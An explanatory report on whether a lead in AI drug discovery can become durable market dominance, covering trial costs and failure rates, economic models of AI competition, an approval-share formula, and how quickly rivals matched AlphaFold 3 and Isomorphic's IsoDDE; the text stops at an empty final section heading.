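# AI Drug Discovery and Durable Market Dominance

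## How a new drug earns money, and what durable dominance would mean

AI drug discovery is the use of machine learning to find new medicines. Researchers use it to choose a protein in the body to target, design a molecule that acts on that protein, or identify patients the molecule might help. Investors have put billions of dollars into the field since the early 2010s. By 2022, about 150 firms were applying AI to small-molecule drug design alone, according to Santoro (2026) in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

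Some people expect AI to change who owns the drug industry as well as how it works. They think a lead in AI grows by itself and lets its owner dominate the industries that use AI. This winner-takes-all claim looks especially plausible for medicines, because an inventor can patent a new molecule and stop everyone else from selling it for years, whereas rivals can often match the text, code or advice that an AI system produces. If a lead in AI turns into lasting market power anywhere, it should do so here, and patients and governments would then have to buy much of their medicine from a single seller.

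### From target to pharmacy

Almost all drugs work by changing what a protein does, and that protein is called the drug's target. A developer chooses a target, then makes and tests molecules until one acts on it well enough, and looks safe enough in cells and animals, to try in people. This molecule, called the candidate, then goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 is used to find what dose the body tolerates, in a few dozen people who are often healthy. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and provides the first real evidence of whether the candidate has any effect on the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, warns in its patient guide *Step 3* that trials of this size cannot show whether a drug is beneficial. Phase 3 is meant to establish this, with 300 to 3,000 patients.

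*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the average cost of each stage of drug development from FDA records and thousands of contracts that companies negotiated for trials between 2000 and 2018.

| Stage | What it tests | People per trial | Months until the next stage begins | Cash cost ($ million, 2018) | Share moving on |
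|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Whether the molecule is fit to try in people | none | 31 | 11.8 | 68.0% |
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose | 51 | 17 | 7.1 | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | First signs of benefit, side effects | 235 | 27 | 21.0 | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | Whether patients benefit, rarer harms | 630 | 26 | 89.3 | 65.5% |
| FDA review | Whether the evidence justifies sale | none | 16 (to approval) | 2.6 | 88.3% |

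Multiplying the rates in the last column gives the share of molecules entering the laboratory stage that reach the market, which is 8.5%. This share ranges from 4.1% in cancer to 17.8% in blood diseases. Counting only from Phase 1, the average is about 12.5%, slightly higher than other estimates. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, gathered failure rates from 25 publications and found that about 91% of the candidates in trials during the 2010s failed, about the same as in the 1960s.

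The months in the table add up to just under ten years, which is probably optimistic now. IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data, puts the 2025 median for the human stages alone at 10 years (*Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval*, 2026).

Developing one successful drug costs $172.7 million in cash, including about $41 million for follow-up studies after approval. Companies also pay for drugs that fail, so Sertkaya and colleagues divide each stage's cost by the chance that a drug at that stage will reach the market, which raises the total to $515.8 million. Adding 11% a year for the time the money is tied up brings it to $879.3 million. Estimates vary a lot. For drugs approved in 2019, *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* gives a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion. *Rethinking pharmaceutical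 development* cites $2.56 billion, from a study by DiMasi and colleagues that relied on companies' self-reported costs.

The laboratory stage takes only 6.8% of the cash spent on a successful drug, so in cash terms Santoro is right that AI has made the cheap end of drug development cheaper and left the expensive end where it was. But the stage's share rises to 27.0% after counting failures, because about twelve molecules have to enter it for one to reach the market. It rises to 40.2% after adding the cost of capital, because firms spend this money longest before any return. The 40% is uncertain, since direct data are scarce and Sertkaya and colleagues took the laboratory share from an older study's ratio. Still, a firm whose AI made early work much quicker and less wasteful would save substantial money, though its rivals might save as much with similar AI.

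A drug earns nothing from sales until it is approved. It then has a period of exclusivity, when patents and regulatory rules keep copies off the market and the owner can charge far more than the drug costs to make. A patent's term starts at filing, well before approval, so slow trials leave fewer years of patent-protected sales. When protection ends, other companies sell generics (copies of a chemical drug) or biosimilars (close copies of a biological one), and the original's earnings usually drop. The Japanese company Takeda will soon face this with Entyvio, a bowel-disease drug with sales of more than $6 billion a year and patents that expire later this decade. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) lists six newer medicines that Takeda expects to help replace the lost sales.

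### Two ways for a drug to fail

A candidate can fail because the molecule is poor, for example because it damages the liver, breaks down before it reaches its target, or sticks to the wrong protein. A molecule that works as designed can also fail, because acting on its target does not help patients with the disease. Santoro explains AI's uneven record by this difference. Whether a molecule binds to a protein is a matter of chemistry and physics, with firm rules and plenty of data, but the effect of blocking that protein on a disease depends on biology that researchers only partly understand.

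A simple probability argument attributes most drug failures to badly chosen targets. Hingorani, Kuan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, consider every pairing of 20,000 human genes, each coding for a protein, with 10,000 diseases. They assume that about 100 genes help cause any given disease, so one pairing in 200 is real. Suppose researchers test pairings at random, with experiments that detect 80% of the real ones and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. Of 20,000 pairings, 100 are real, and 80 of those test positive. So do 995 of the 19,900 that are not real. False positives therefore make up 92.6% of the 1,075 positive results, and a company that develops drugs based on them will discover the mistake only in expensive trials.

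The model is crude because it assumes that drugs fail in trials only when their targets are wrong, and that researchers choose targets at random. Its closeness to the observed failure rate may therefore be partly luck. Genetics offers firmer evidence. If people who carry a variant of some gene get a disease more or less often than others, the protein that gene codes for is probably involved in the disease. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to launch as those without it. In most disease areas the advantage was largest in Phases 2 and 3, where a drug has to show that it works. Only 4.8% of the target and disease pairings then in trials had such support, so there is plenty of room to choose targets better.

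How failures divide between the two causes is harder to determine. Mao and Yan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, attribute 50 to 60% of Phase 2 failures to lack of efficacy and another 30% to safety. But a drug can show no benefit even if its target is right, because the dose may have been too low or the trial may have enrolled the wrong patients. Researchers still debate this. Groenen offered other interpretations of Filipova and colleagues' failure data, and the published reply, *Six decades of evidence*, maintains that the evidence does not show that most efficacy failures result from decisions about how to run trials.

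Suppose a firm's AI designed molecules so well that every candidate passed Phase 1, and changed nothing else. Given the averages in the table, the share of drugs entering trials that reach the market would rise from about 12.5% to 21%. If the AI instead chose targets well enough to double the Phase 2 success rate, the share would reach 25%. Either gain would be worth a great deal, but at least three in four candidates would still fail. The firm with the best model for designing molecules might not also have the best model of disease.

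### What "AI-discovered" can mean

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). That claim depends on what counts as "AI-discovered", and there is no agreed threshold. The term can mean that AI found the target, designed the molecule, chose the disease or patient group, or found a new use for an old drug.

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's pill for a scarring lung disease, has a strong claim to the label because its developers credit generative AI with both the target and the molecule. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that Takeda hopes to sell, has a more doubtful claim. Its discoverer, Nimbus Therapeutics, used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a target that researchers already knew. Nimbus's head of research said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the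 term I would use". Baricitinib is an arthritis drug that Incyte developed and Eli Lilly licensed. As *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* recounts, the AI company BenevolentAI later identified it as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and trials supported the prediction. The prediction was valuable, but BenevolentAI did not own the drug.

How a company uses AI therefore affects its chance of dominating a drug class. A new target can create a new class of drugs, while a new molecule for a familiar target usually joins a class that already exists or soon will. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, looked at programmes in which small drug companies had verifiably used AI. The largest group used it to design molecules, typically against known targets. Fewer used it to find targets, and only a handful did both. This suggests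 that AI is currently more likely to add competitors within a class than to give one company a class of its own.

### One product, one class, the whole industry

"Dominance" can mean at least three things in the drug business. The narrowest is dominance of one product, which a patent is designed to grant by letting only its owner sell that molecule for some years.

A class is a set of different molecules with the same mechanism. The first to win approval is the first-in-class drug, and later ones are follow-on drugs. A patent on one molecule does not normally stop a rival from finding another that acts on the same target, and being first does not guarantee high sales or a lasting lead. Bristol Myers Squibb launched Sotyktu, a psoriasis pill that blocks the protein TYK2, in 2022. It has had no direct competitor since, but pharmaphorum reports sales of only $291 million in 2025. In a head-to-head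 trial, zasocitinib, which blocks the same protein, cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients after 16 weeks, against 14% for Sotyktu. The FDA should decide on zasocitinib by mid-March 2027.

Dominance of the whole industry is far larger than either. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, sold about $25 billion in 2024, roughly 1.5% of a world market that *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* puts at $1,646 billion. New drugs also come from many places. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) counts 79 new active substances launched worldwide in 2025 and 388 over five years. A firm that wanted a quarter of those launches would need about 20 a year. At ordinary success rates, that would require about 160 candidates entering Phase 1 every year.

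Money alone does not rule out one firm launching 20 drugs a year. At Sertkaya and colleagues' estimate of the cost per drug, including failures, 20 launches would cost about $10 billion a year, while drug companies together invested well over $100 billion in 2024. Higher cost estimates would multiply that total, and a firm whose drugs succeeded more often than its rivals' would spend less. The winner-takes-all claim is about lasting dominance on this scale. Durable dominance here means that one firm holds a large share of new approvals or drug sales, across several diseases, for longer than one product's protection lasts. A company with a single hugely profitable drug does not meet this definition.

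### The chain from an AI lead to durable dominance

For a lead in AI to end in durable dominance, several things have to happen in turn:

1. One firm's models stay ahead of its rivals' for years.
2. Those models produce better candidates, through better molecules, better targets or both.
3. The better candidates become more approved drugs than rivals can manage.
4. The approved drugs earn protected sales, and follow-on drugs do not take too much of them.
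5. The AI's owner keeps the profits. If the owner works only upstream, making models and design tools, the companies downstream that test, register and sell medicines may keep most of the money.
6. The owner spends those profits, and what it learns from its trials, on AI that widens the lead.

Drug companies have always used the income from one product to pay for the next, as Takeda is doing now. For the winner-takes-all claim to hold, this reinvestment must also buy an advantage that competitors cannot buy with their own money.

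Some links can be weaker than others. A firm with far more candidates than anyone else could tolerate average odds in trials, and a firm with excellent targets could afford to give partners a generous share. But if any link fails outright, the chain breaks, however good the models at the start of it are. Each of the following sections tests one or more of these links.

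## What economic theory says about carrying an AI lead into drug markets

Few people state the winner-takes-all claim outright. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) set out most of the reasoning behind it in *Concentrating Intelligence*, but they leave open whether "a single dominant firm" or many firms will supply the AI that much of the world economy runs on. The OECD's 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, comes closer to the step that matters for medicines, listing the "leveraging of upstream advantages into downstream dominance" among the risks to competition.

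The bluntest claim about AI dominance is hearsay. In *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left*, the MIT economist Catalini reports that the investor Gavin Baker attributed it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The claim is that a lab might one day become the only private company in the world. An Anthropic researcher flatly denied it. Amodei's published forecast, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is milder. He imagined AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the firms that apply AI together earning about $3 trillion a year. He also warned that the leader in AI could gain a "runaway advantage", but he was writing about countries.

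### Why a lead in AI might grow

Frontier models are expensive to train. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and spending of this kind had been roughly tripling every year. Once a model is trained, serving another customer costs little, and the same model can edit prose, check code or give health advice. For a given training cost, the firm with the most customers therefore spends the least on training per customer. Whether the market can support several firms or only one depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market does, and Korinek and Vipra think either outcome is possible.

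Data can also extend a lead, because users generate data that improves the model, and a better model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra think this feedback matters for language models, although user data are not the main reason the models improve. But they also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that laggards can benefit more than leaders if each extra batch of data adds less than the one before. In drug development the equivalent data would be trial results, and a firm that picks a target today may wait most of a decade to learn whether it picked well. Established drug companies also have archives of past trials that a new AI company lacks.

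A good AI model helps its owner build the next one, an advantage peculiar to AI. If progress does not get harder too quickly, the leading lab pulls further and further ahead, and in the extreme case a model improves itself without human help. Korinek and Vipra cited as evidence that AI was producing a quarter of Google's new code when they wrote. By 2026, Amodei was reporting that it wrote all or nearly all of the code for some of Anthropic's engineers. But Anthropic's rivals also use AI to write code, so the feedback widens a lead only if the leader gains more from it than its rivals do.

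So far, leads in AI have been short. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4. The OECD finds that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in about three years, and that models typically held such a position for only a few months. Its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

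*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, reports a concentration index for frontier-model developers of about 490 in 2025. The index sums the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly would score 10,000 and 20 equal firms would score 500. But revenue can be much more concentrated than capability. At the end of 2023, products powered by OpenAI's models took 69% of spending on generative AI.

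### From the best model to the best drug company

A firm with a clear lead in AI can sell its model to drug companies or keep it and make drugs itself. If it sells to all of them, it earns fees, and no drug company gains an edge over the others. If it keeps the model to itself, it gives up those fees and has to learn a very different business.

It could also do some of both, by owning a drug company and giving rival drug companies worse access. Korinek and Vipra describe this as a danger of vertical integration, in which one owner controls several stages of production. They point out that OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) formally models how an AI provider that competes with its own customers may profit by degrading their service without changing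 its prices.

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) show in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* that an AI provider may not need to own a downstream firm to profit from its market. In their analysis, two competing firms pay one provider to adapt its AI model to each firm's data and then to run it. As computing gets cheaper, the provider's profits rise, while the firms' profits may fall.

Both models start from a single dominant provider, so they assume the lasting lead that supporters of the winner-takes-all claim have to prove. *The Inference Bottleneck* itself counts three major providers selling to businesses in April 2026. A drug company that gets poor service from one can switch to another, and will lose little if the new provider is only a few months behind.

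*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft paper by Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), models industries in which any firm can buy AI. Adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt first and take market share from small ones. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win back some of that share. In the model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. The paper puts current US adoption at about 18%.

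The US data fit this reasonably well. Between 2010 and 2018, the concentration index rose about 30% more in industries whose share of AI-related job adverts grew one standard deviation faster. From 2019 to 2025, the difference was close to zero. These results cover the whole economy and provide little evidence about a lab that refuses to sell its best model.

### Who profits from an invention

In 1986 the economist David Teece proposed a way to predict whether an inventor or someone else will profit from an invention. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, applies it to generative AI, and Gans sums up the paper's argument in two conditions. The inventor must be able to prevent imitation, and nobody else can hold a complementary asset that the inventor needs. An inventor who can prevent imitation but has no factory can still bargain with factory owners. If the inventor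 has neither a factory nor a way to prevent imitation, the profits will probably go to others.

Catalini thinks AI labs are in a weak position on both counts. Rivals learn quickly from any model on the market, so the profits go to whoever controls what remains scarce, such as customers, private data or physical infrastructure. He compares the labs to the Pennsylvania Railroad of the 1870s, the world's largest freight carrier, which relied on Standard Oil for most of its oil traffic. When an affiliate of the railroad moved into oil refining, Standard Oil took its freight to rival lines. After a price war, the affiliate sold its assets to Standard Oil. A lab that sells AI to drug companies while developing its own drugs runs a similar risk.

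But Catalini makes an exception for biology and medicine, where a patent can turn "a tiny lead into a defensible right to exclude others". Even if rivals can easily imitate the AI model, they can't legally copy the patented molecules it designs. An AI firm that owns its molecules therefore meets the first condition much better than one that sells software.

On the second condition, a newcomer to the drug business needs trials, factories and a sales force, all of which other firms already have. It can hire much of this, though. Companies such as IQVIA run trials for a fee, which makes it harder for established drug companies to demand harsh terms from a newcomer. Private data are harder to buy in. Catalini expects firms with good data to combine them with freely downloadable models and match the frontier labs on the tasks that matter to those firms, at lower cost. If he is right, an established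 drug company with decades of trial records might gain as much from AI as the lab that invented it.

### More molecules or better predictions

Even a firm that owns its molecules can only sell the ones that get through trials. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* uses an example from economics, in which an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Similarly, a company that can design 1,000 drug candidates a year but can afford to test only ten does not benefit from designing 2,000 unless it also gets better at choosing which ten to test.

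Time works similarly, because the stages follow one another. Laboratory and animal work takes 31 of the 117 months in the previous section's table, so an AI that reduced that time to zero would shorten the whole process by only about a quarter.

Choosing drug candidates better has a surprisingly large effect. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) seeks to explain why drug research became so much less productive as its tools improved. Chemists in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year as in the early 1980s, and the cost of screening them against a protein later fell tenfold. Yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010.

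Scannell and Bosley's model gives every drug candidate two scores. One is its result on a test, such as an experiment in cells or mice. The other is how well it would do in patients, which nobody knows yet. The correlation between these scores is the test's predictive validity. A validity of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it is useless. A company tests many candidates and develops only those with the highest test scores. Scannell and Bosley then ask what fraction of these would succeed.

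Suppose that one candidate in 100 would work, and that a company tests 1,000 for each one it develops. If the test has a predictive validity of 0.4, the formula predicts that about 14% of the chosen candidates will work. Testing ten times as many raises this to about 21%, while keeping the original number and improving the validity to 0.5 raises it to about 23%. A modest improvement in the test therefore raises the success rate more than a tenfold increase in volume. With a very poor test, one with a validity of 0.1, testing ten times as many candidates only raises the success rate from about 2.3% to 2.6%.

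Scannell and Bosley also hypothesize that good tests fall out of use through their own success, because a disease with a reliable animal model soon gets effective drugs and researchers then move on to diseases with worse models. Their mathematical model assumes that scores follow a bell curve, though other distributions gave broadly similar results. It describes the choice of what to test in people, not late-stage trials.

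The model supports the winner-takes-all claim in some respects and weakens it in others. An AI that mostly produces more molecules gives its owner a small advantage, since volume was never the main problem. But a firm whose AI predicted human results slightly better than its rivals' tests could have far more success with the same budget. Both the firm and its rivals might fail to notice the difference for years, because an improvement of 0.1 is easily lost in experimental noise. The firm would then find it hard to build on its advantage or persuade investors that it existed.

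### From success rates to a share of approvals

BIO, the US biotechnology trade association, put success rates for 2011 to 2020 at 52.0% in Phase 1, 28.9% in Phase 2, 57.8% in Phase 3 and 90.6% at regulatory review. Multiplied together, these rates imply that 7.9% of the candidates that enter trials are approved. Sertkaya and colleagues' rates imply 12.5%, so BIO's lower figure leaves AI more room to help, and the resulting advantage could be larger.

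Suppose that rivals' candidates reach the market with probability *p*, and that one firm's candidates do so *k* times as often. The firm starts a share *s* of all the candidates entering trials. For every 100 candidates in the industry, it wins 100 × *s* × *k* × *p* approvals, and its rivals win 100 × (1 − *s*) × *p*. The 100 and the *p* cancel out, which leaves the firm's share of approvals:

*sk* / (1 − *s* + *sk*)

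The table applies this to firms of three sizes.

| What the firm's AI achieves | Candidates reaching market | *k* | Share of approvals with 5% of trial starts | With 10% | With 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.9% | 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| Phase 1 success of 75% | 11.4% | 1.4 | 7.1% | 13.8% | 32.5% |
| Double the Phase 2 success | 15.7% | 2 | 9.5% | 18.2% | 40.0% |
| Both | 22.7% | 2.9 | 13.2% | 24.3% | 49.0% |
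| Success for every candidate | 100% | 12.7 | 40.1% | 58.5% | 80.9% |

To dominate approvals, a firm needs a large share of trials as well as a better success rate. A firm with 5% of trial starts would win less than 10% of approvals even if it doubled its Phase 2 success rate, which would be an extraordinary achievement. Even if every drug it tested were approved, it would win about 40%. With twice its rivals' success rate, a firm would need about one in seven trial starts to win a quarter of approvals.

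The formula counts all approvals equally, although one drug can earn a hundred times as much as another. It also assumes that the firm's success rate does not fall as it tests more candidates, and that its rivals never improve. Its most doubtful assumption is that *s*, the firm's share of trial starts, stays constant. If AI makes good candidates cheap and abundant, a firm could start far more trials than it does now. In the table, a firm with double the normal success rate raises its share of approvals from under 10% to 40% when its share of trial starts grows from 5% to 25%.

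At the averages in the previous section, putting 100 extra candidates through Phase 1 would still cost about $710 million, and later phases account for most of the cost of trials. A technology giant could afford this. The OECD brief reports that the five largest US technology firms made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, which is more than the whole drug industry spends on research. A company of that size could fund a large share of the world's drug trials if it expected them to be profitable. Finding enough patients and enough good drug targets would be harder.

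A firm could also grow by reinvesting its profits. Suppose its share of trial starts in each generation of drugs equals its share of approvals in the previous one. A firm that began with 5% of trial starts and had twice its rivals' success rate would win 9.5% of approvals in the first generation, 17% in the second, 30% in the third, 46% in the fourth and 63% in the fifth. This is a simple version of the winner-takes-all claim. But if each generation takes ten years, the firm would need 50 years to pass 50%, and it would have to maintain twice its rivals' success rate throughout. Outside investors could speed this up by paying for more trials as soon as early results looked good, but they could just as easily fund a rival that had copied the method.

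### When every firm can design molecules

Santoro's argument about where the value lies is based on copying. Investors have crowded into molecule design, where AI works best, and so many firms can now do it that competition drives down returns. He says the biotech company Absci can design an antibody after testing fewer than 100 candidates, while older methods screened libraries of millions. Insilico says it went from target to candidate in about 18 months for $2.6 million. But if most firms can make these savings, *k* returns to 1 and no firm gains market share.

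A research head at a mid-sized drug company told Smith (2026), in *AI's Bottleneck Problem*, that the company had signed three AI partnerships in a year and was doing nothing different from its competitors, which were using the same few AI suppliers, pursuing the same targets and working from much the same data. This is one conversation, and Smith's own worry is that research will become less varied. Still, a company gains no advantage over its competitors from AI that they can all buy from the same supplier.

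Santoro accepts that an AI model able to predict efficacy would change the result. Failures account for most of the cost of a new drug, so he expects even a small reduction in efficacy failures to be worth much more than another tool for designing molecules. Scannell and Bosley's model supports his view, because most laboratory tests predict efficacy in patients badly. Early trial records of AI-discovered drugs hint at better results in Phase 1 than in Phase 2, which suggests that nobody has an AI model that can predict efficacy yet.

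An advantage in predicting efficacy would also have to stay exclusive. A firm could keep the workings of its model secret more easily than it could hide the model's predictions. Once it starts human trials against a new target, competitors can usually find out what the target is and design their own molecules for it. They would be using the firm's predictions for free, a few years late. The firm would keep its head start and its patents on particular molecules, and it would also have avoided the bad targets that its rivals were still paying to test. That last saving is hard to copy because rivals can't see which trials the firm decided not to run.

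### If AI speeds up the whole process

All of this assumes that drug development is slow. Amodei thinks powerful AI would change that. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them and invents new methods, rather than a tool for analysing data. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that they depend more on ingenuity than on money. For example, scientists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

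Amodei responds to the obvious objection about clinical trials by arguing that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and a small benefit is hard to tell from chance. As a rule of thumb, doubling the size of the effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, partly because the vaccines worked so well. Amodei also expects AI to produce cell and animal models, or even simulations, that predict more accurately what will happen in people. That accuracy is predictive validity, and Scannell and Bosley's model implies very large gains if AI could raise it substantially.

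Amodei describes his forecasts as guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI. He also accepts that cells take time to grow and that experiments often have to run in sequence, and he is very sceptical that biology could advance by a century in a single year. But the direction of his argument is reasonable, and it weakens any case against dominance that rests only on trials being slow.

His essay is about how fast medicine could advance and leaves open who would own the results. If several labs have similar AI, each can offer a virtual biologist, and the whole industry speeds up. In the share formula, everyone's *p* rises and *k* stays near 1.

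Faster development would still help a leader that had something to protect. If each generation of drugs took one year instead of ten, the firm with twice its rivals' success rate would win more than half of all approvals in about five years. Five years is a long time to hold a lead in AI at present, but far more plausible than fifty. A lead of a few months might be enough if the firm used it to design and patent the best molecules for hundreds of targets before its rivals' models caught up. It would then have to get those molecules through trials while competitors with equally good AI looked for different molecules that hit the same targets.

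## Tests of drug-design models and how fast rivals match them

Since 2024, leads in drug-design AI have lasted between about five months and two years. Rivals have caught up faster on proteins similar to well-studied ones than on antibodies and unfamiliar proteins, where a lead is worth more. No firm has yet stayed ahead for the many years that the winner-takes-all claim requires, though Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, may have begun such a lead.

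### What the models predict

Most small-molecule drugs work by fitting into a pocket on their target protein, so chemists want to know the protein's shape with the drug in place. Co-folding models predict this from the protein's sequence and the drug's chemical structure, calculating a position for every atom in both. Researchers compare the prediction with a structure measured in a laboratory. They usually count it as correct if the drug's atoms are, on average, within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of their measured positions.

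Many best-selling drugs are antibodies, which are large proteins that stick to other proteins. Researchers grade predictions of how an antibody attaches to its target with DockQ, a score from 0 to 1. A prediction that scores above 0.23 counts as acceptable, and one above 0.8 counts as high quality.

Some models also predict how strongly a molecule binds, which chemists otherwise estimate with slow physics simulations. Generative models design new molecules or antibodies. To test a generative model, a laboratory makes its designs and measures the hit rate, which is the share that bind.

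### How quickly rivals matched AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It placed the drug correctly in 76% of cases on PoseBusters, a standard test set. Their paper described the method in detail, but the licence barred commercial use, so other groups had the means and a reason to copy it. In an October 2024 preprint, the start-up Chai Discovery reported that its model Chai-1 scored 77% on the same test. MIT researchers released Boltz-1 a month later, and ByteDance released Protenix in January 2025. The open-source OpenFold3 came out in October 2025 (Voss, 2026, *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design*).

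These copies almost fully matched AlphaFold 3, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Boltz-2, released in June 2025, could also predict binding strength, which AlphaFold 3 could not.

Some copies were much further behind on antibodies. Isomorphic Labs (2026) tested its own newer model on 334 antibody complexes and found that it made high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2. These ratios imply that AlphaFold 3 made high-quality predictions more than eight times as often as Boltz-2, which came out 13 months after AlphaFold 3.

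Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, tested several models on 164 recent antibody complexes that differ from older ones. Their own open-source model, OpenDDE, ranked first.

| Model | Preprint or release | Months after AlphaFold 3 | Acceptable antibody predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | October 2024 | 5 | 16.7% |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | 6 | 25.0% |
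| Protenix | January 2025 | 8 | 50.0% (later version) |
| OpenFold3 | October 2025 | 17 | 21.9% |
| ESMFold2 | June 2026 | 25 | 51.0% |
| OpenDDE | July 2026 | 26 | 66.4% |

A chart in the same paper places AlphaFold 3 below Protenix-v2, which ByteDance described in April 2026. Rivals therefore took at most 23 months to overtake AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, compared with five months to match it on PoseBusters.

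OpenDDE makes several predictions for each complex and ranks them. At least one was acceptable in 80.1% of cases, but the top-ranked prediction was acceptable in only 66.4%, so better ranking would improve its results. Picking the best prediction is harder than generating more of them, much as Scannell and Bosley found for drug candidates.

### Isomorphic's closed model

Isomorphic announced its newer model, IsoDDE, on 10 February 2026 and has kept it for its own work and its partners'. Dubach's *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* reports that IsoDDE succeeded in 50% of cases on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, a small-molecule test, compared with about 23% for AlphaFold 3. Its predictions of binding strength had a correlation of 0.85 with laboratory measurements, compared with 0.78 for the leading physics method. Squaring these correlations shows that IsoDDE accounted for about 72% of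 the variation in binding strength, and the physics method for 61%.

Isomorphic Labs also reports that IsoDDE located a hidden pocket on the protein cereblon using only the protein's sequence. A laboratory had already found this pocket, so the result was a check on the model. For 15 years, researchers had believed there was one main way to drug cereblon, through a different pocket.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who works on open-source versions of AlphaFold, told Scientific American that IsoDDE was an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4". He was most impressed by its results on molecules very different from those in its training data.

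OpenDDE came out five months after IsoDDE. Its developers claim "IsoDDE-level" accuracy in the abstract but later describe a remaining gap on antibodies. They had to compare it with Isomorphic's published figures because outsiders cannot run IsoDDE. Even so, they got close quickly and cheaply. Training took about 414,000 chip-hours, which would cost less than $1 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, excluding salaries and failed attempts.

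IsoDDE's lead in small molecules looks more durable. Hua and colleagues do not claim to have matched it there, and their early analyses suggest that a model's performance on protein pairs is a poor guide to its performance on small molecules. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, August 2026) described a new open model as comparable to AlphaFold 3 on recent complexes. So six months after IsoDDE, a new open model for small molecules had only reached the 2024 standard. Dubach guessed that Isomorphic had 18 to 24 months before the field caught up. That now seems too long for antibodies, but it could be right for small molecules.

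Secrecy may make leads last longer from now on. Teams trying to match AlphaFold 3 could follow its published method, but Isomorphic's 27-page report on IsoDDE offers little help to anyone trying to reproduce it. Isomorphic had presumably used IsoDDE for some time before announcing it, so counting from the announcement understates its lead.

Open followers may also become scarcer. Boltz, the company that grew out of the MIT project, built its reputation on free models but began selling closed ones in 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026) reports that six of the world's 20 largest drug companies now pay for its platform. This change hurts open research but doesn't give any one drug company an advantage.

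### Familiar and unfamiliar proteins

AlphaFold 3 scored 76% on PoseBusters and about 23% on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses. Much of the difference comes from how closely the test cases resemble the model's training data. Co-folding models are trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. Popular drug targets appear there many times, often with similar molecules in the same pocket. A model can score well on another such molecule by repeating a position from its training data.

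Many structures published after a model's training closely resemble older ones, so testing only on new structures does not rule out memorisation. *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar et al., 2025) therefore introduces Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that sorts test cases by their similarity to the training data.

An average score can hide a large lead. Suppose that 80% of the cases in a test involve familiar proteins and 20% involve new ones. A model that gets 90% of the familiar cases and 20% of the new ones right scores 76% overall. A rival that gets 90% and 50% right scores 82%. The overall scores differ by only six points, but the rival is right two and a half times as often on new proteins, which are where a firm would look for a first-in-class drug.

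Accuracy can vary greatly between proteins. Colbert reports that the open model, OpenBind-0, had a correct answer among its top 25 predictions 92.2% of the time for an enzyme from a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease. The rate was 28.2% for the enzyme FatA, and 7.7% and 6.7% for the enzymes that copy the dengue and Zika viruses. The dengue and Zika enzymes are flexible and unlike the training data, and models often predicted the wrong pocket for them. Extra training on structures of the target protein helped in some cases but not others.

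### Designs that laboratories have made and tested

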